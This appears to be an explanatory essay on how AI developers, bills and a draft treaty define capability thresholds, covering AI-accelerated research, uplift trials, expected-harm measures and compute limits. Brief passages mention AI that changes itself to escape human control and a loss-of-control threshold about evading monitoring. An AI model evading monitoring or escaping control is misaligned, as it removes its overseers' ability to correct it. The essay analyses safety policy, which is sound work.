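The other way to meet Anthropic's research threshold is for AI progress to become twice as fast, at least partly because AI is doing the research. Twice as fast means that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. If models normally improve as much in a year as they would from 9 times the computing power, k times that pace would be equivalent to:

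yearly improvement = 9^k

Doubling the pace would therefore be equivalent to increasing computing power 81-fold each year. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires progress five times as fast, equivalent to a yearly increase of about 59,000-fold, and the faster pace must last for several months. OpenAI gives the example of an improvement as large as the one from its o1 model to o3 taking only four weeks.

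Anthropic's threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the company would otherwise expect, and also twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that AI caused a substantial part of the increase, so a company that only hired more people or bought more chips wouldn't meet it.

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that AI would not meet its threshold by only offsetting a slowdown in progress. Suppose new ideas become harder to find, so that progress would fall to half its usual pace without AI, but AI brings it back to normal. AI has then doubled the pace, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic wouldn't count this because the steady trend might simply continue, and the threshold is meant to detect the start of a process in which AI improves AI faster and faster. The company admits that the threshold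 "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Google's version applies once AI has sped up progress "substantially" compared with historical rates, but Google doesn't give a number. It can use its own records to judge this because it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into AI research than it does.

Applying these thresholds requires a unit of progress and an estimate of how much of any change in progress AI caused, but not a judgment about who the best researcher is. The thresholds can also apply too late, because Google's covers only an acceleration that has already happened. Anthropic's also covers one that the company expects.

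### The dispute over OpenAI's red line

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, argues that nobody can measure OpenAI's Critical threshold. The framework describes the first condition only as a "superhuman research-scientist agent", without naming a test or specifying which scientists the agent has to beat. The second condition doesn't define a generational improvement or specify how many months "several" is.

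The post also argues that both conditions come too late. By the time an AI is a better researcher than any human, there may be little time left to react. If "several months" means six, progress at five times the usual speed would add two and a half years' worth of improvement before the threshold applied, which the post rounds up to about three. The post prefers Anthropic's twofold threshold.

A lower threshold would apply earlier but is harder to detect. The post cites an Epoch AI estimate that better training methods halve the computing power needed for the same result every 4.5 to 14.3 months (95 percent range). If estimates for two separate periods were each this uncertain, with independent errors, error alone could easily make them differ by a factor of 2.3. A twofold change might therefore go unnoticed, though a fivefold one would stand out. The post suggests that even a fivefold change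 could be lost in the uncertainty, which is possible over a few months. Much recent progress also comes from later stages of training, which are harder to measure.

A defender of OpenAI could reply that vague thresholds have advantages. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance because its best tests kept changing and the specified ones might miss new dangers or be too cautious. A company can also apply a vague threshold cautiously. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold, even without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule out that the model had. And either of the two conditions is enough, so the second can still apply when the first is vague.

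This reply is reasonable if the people applying the threshold want to be cautious. But OpenAI makes the decision itself and has a commercial interest in the result. According to the post, self-improvement was the only tracked risk in OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.5 that no outside organisation had evaluated. Under its own rules, OpenAI should also track a risk this way only if tests can follow it closely. The call for independent evaluators is the post's strongest point, because judgement matters more when a threshold's wording is vague.

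The post proposes that development should stop when AI succeeds half the time at tasks that take a good human researcher two months. The threshold is two months because that is roughly how long it takes to write a paper that a leading AI conference would accept. The length of task that AI could complete was then doubling about every three and a half months, which by the post's estimate left roughly two years to prepare.

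This proposal is more precise and doesn't refer to the best human, but "two months" could mean about 330 hours of full-time work or about 1,460 hours by the calendar. At the post's rate of doubling, AI would reach the second figure about seven months after the first. Somebody would also have to pay skilled people to do many tasks that last for months, or estimate how long those tasks would take them.

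### Measuring harm instead of skill

Thresholds for misuse can be defined without ranking people, by what people could do with a model that they couldn't do without it. For instance, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry if it would meaningfully help a novice with only a basic technical background create a known threat, compared with someone who had unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

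Researchers can test whether a model helps people by giving one group the model and another group only the internet. Anthropic ran such a trial for Mythos 5, with seven chemists who had the model and three who didn't, and found that the model helped significantly. Ten people are too few to measure the effect precisely. Adding participants would solve that problem, but it is a very inefficient way to find the world's best chemist.

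Google's thresholds go further and refer to additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. If an attack that would kill 10,000 people has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the expected harm is 100 deaths a year. A model that raised the chance to 3 percent would add 200 expected deaths a year. But nobody knows either probability with much confidence, because such attacks are extremely rare.

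Cyberattacks are easier to test, because a tester can run an attack on a copy of the target and see whether it works. After testing a model more advanced than GPT-5.6 Sol, though, OpenAI concluded only that it could not rule out its Critical level for cyberattacks. That threshold requires success against "many" well-protected systems, and OpenAI doesn't specify how many. A threshold based on effects can be vague too, but more testing can settle some of the uncertainty without anyone having to identify the best human hacker.

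### Bans, bills and computing power

Public proposals often define superintelligence by comparing it with humans. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This could mean outperforming each individual human, or all of humanity working together.

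The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025, sets a much lower bar. Its definition of superintelligence requires an AI to match or exceed human performance in most areas. The AI must also be able to work independently for long periods and potentially change itself in ways that escape human control. The bill doesn't specify which humans are the standard. If the standard is ordinary people, its "superintelligence" is close to what many researchers call AGI.

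Developers can't use either definition to determine in advance whether a particular training run is allowed, because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before training it. The bill therefore uses computing power as the threshold for government testing, and developers must submit any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations).

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 paper by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a draft treaty that takes the same approach to a ban. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence. The draft defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations,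 a hundredth of the bill's figure.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, also covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its strictest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses computing power and the same revenue figure.

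These numbers are much easier to check than human ability. For a typical language model:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 17 trillion tokens (pieces of text) takes about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the limit. The developer can calculate this before training starts. Revenue appears in a company's accounts, and a revenue limit spares small companies from the heaviest duties.

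But neither number measures danger. The Epoch AI estimate implies that two years of better methods would let developers reach the same ability with between a third and a fortieth of the computing power. California's law could therefore cover a model today but not an equally capable one built later. A small company could also build a dangerous model and remain below the revenue limit.

The European Union's AI Act compares models with other models instead of with people. It singles out models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations qualifies. Chess programmers similarly rate engines against other engines. But the ability required to qualify rises as the leading models improve, even if the level at which AI becomes dangerous stays the same.

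These laws still use human comparisons. The catastrophic risks covered by California's law include a model causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, by giving "expert-level assistance" with weapons. The law also requires large developers to explain which capability thresholds they use. OpenAI's threshold about "the most expert humans" appears in the document it wrote to comply with this law and the European rules. Regulators might have to identify the best humans to decide whether OpenAI has followed its own framework, though not to decide which companies the law covers.

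### Thresholds without a best human

Even if "the best human" had no definite meaning, limits on computing power and revenue would still work, and so would thresholds based on harm or the pace of research. Anthropic and Google could still ask whether AI can replace their own researchers, as long as they decided whether the AI must match the researchers' total output or do every job.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons would also still work with a small change. It could refer to people who have completed a particular kind of project instead of "world-leading specialists". Neither this change nor a perfect ranking of specialists would have settled the argument about Mythos 5, because the main uncertainty was whether success in a 16-hour planning exercise meant that a team could complete a whole project.

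Three standards would fail: OpenAI's "superhuman research-scientist agent" threshold, the part of its loss-of-control threshold that refers to the most expert humans, and the definition in the Statement on Superintelligence. All three could still identify a system as far ahead of people as Stockfish is in chess, because every candidate for "the best human" would lose to it. But a safety threshold is most useful before the lead becomes that large.

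The Statement on Superintelligence would lose the least by dropping the comparison with top human performance, because a public appeal can leave the details to a treaty. The November draft shows how limits on computing power could supply those details. OpenAI could delete the superhuman agent condition and keep the fivefold acceleration condition, but it would then have no warning before progress sped up. It could replace the deleted condition with Anthropic's question about whether AI can do the work of the company's own researchers. The loss-of-control threshold could keep the part about evading monitoring, since a model that people can't monitor is dangerous even if some experts are still better than it at their jobs.
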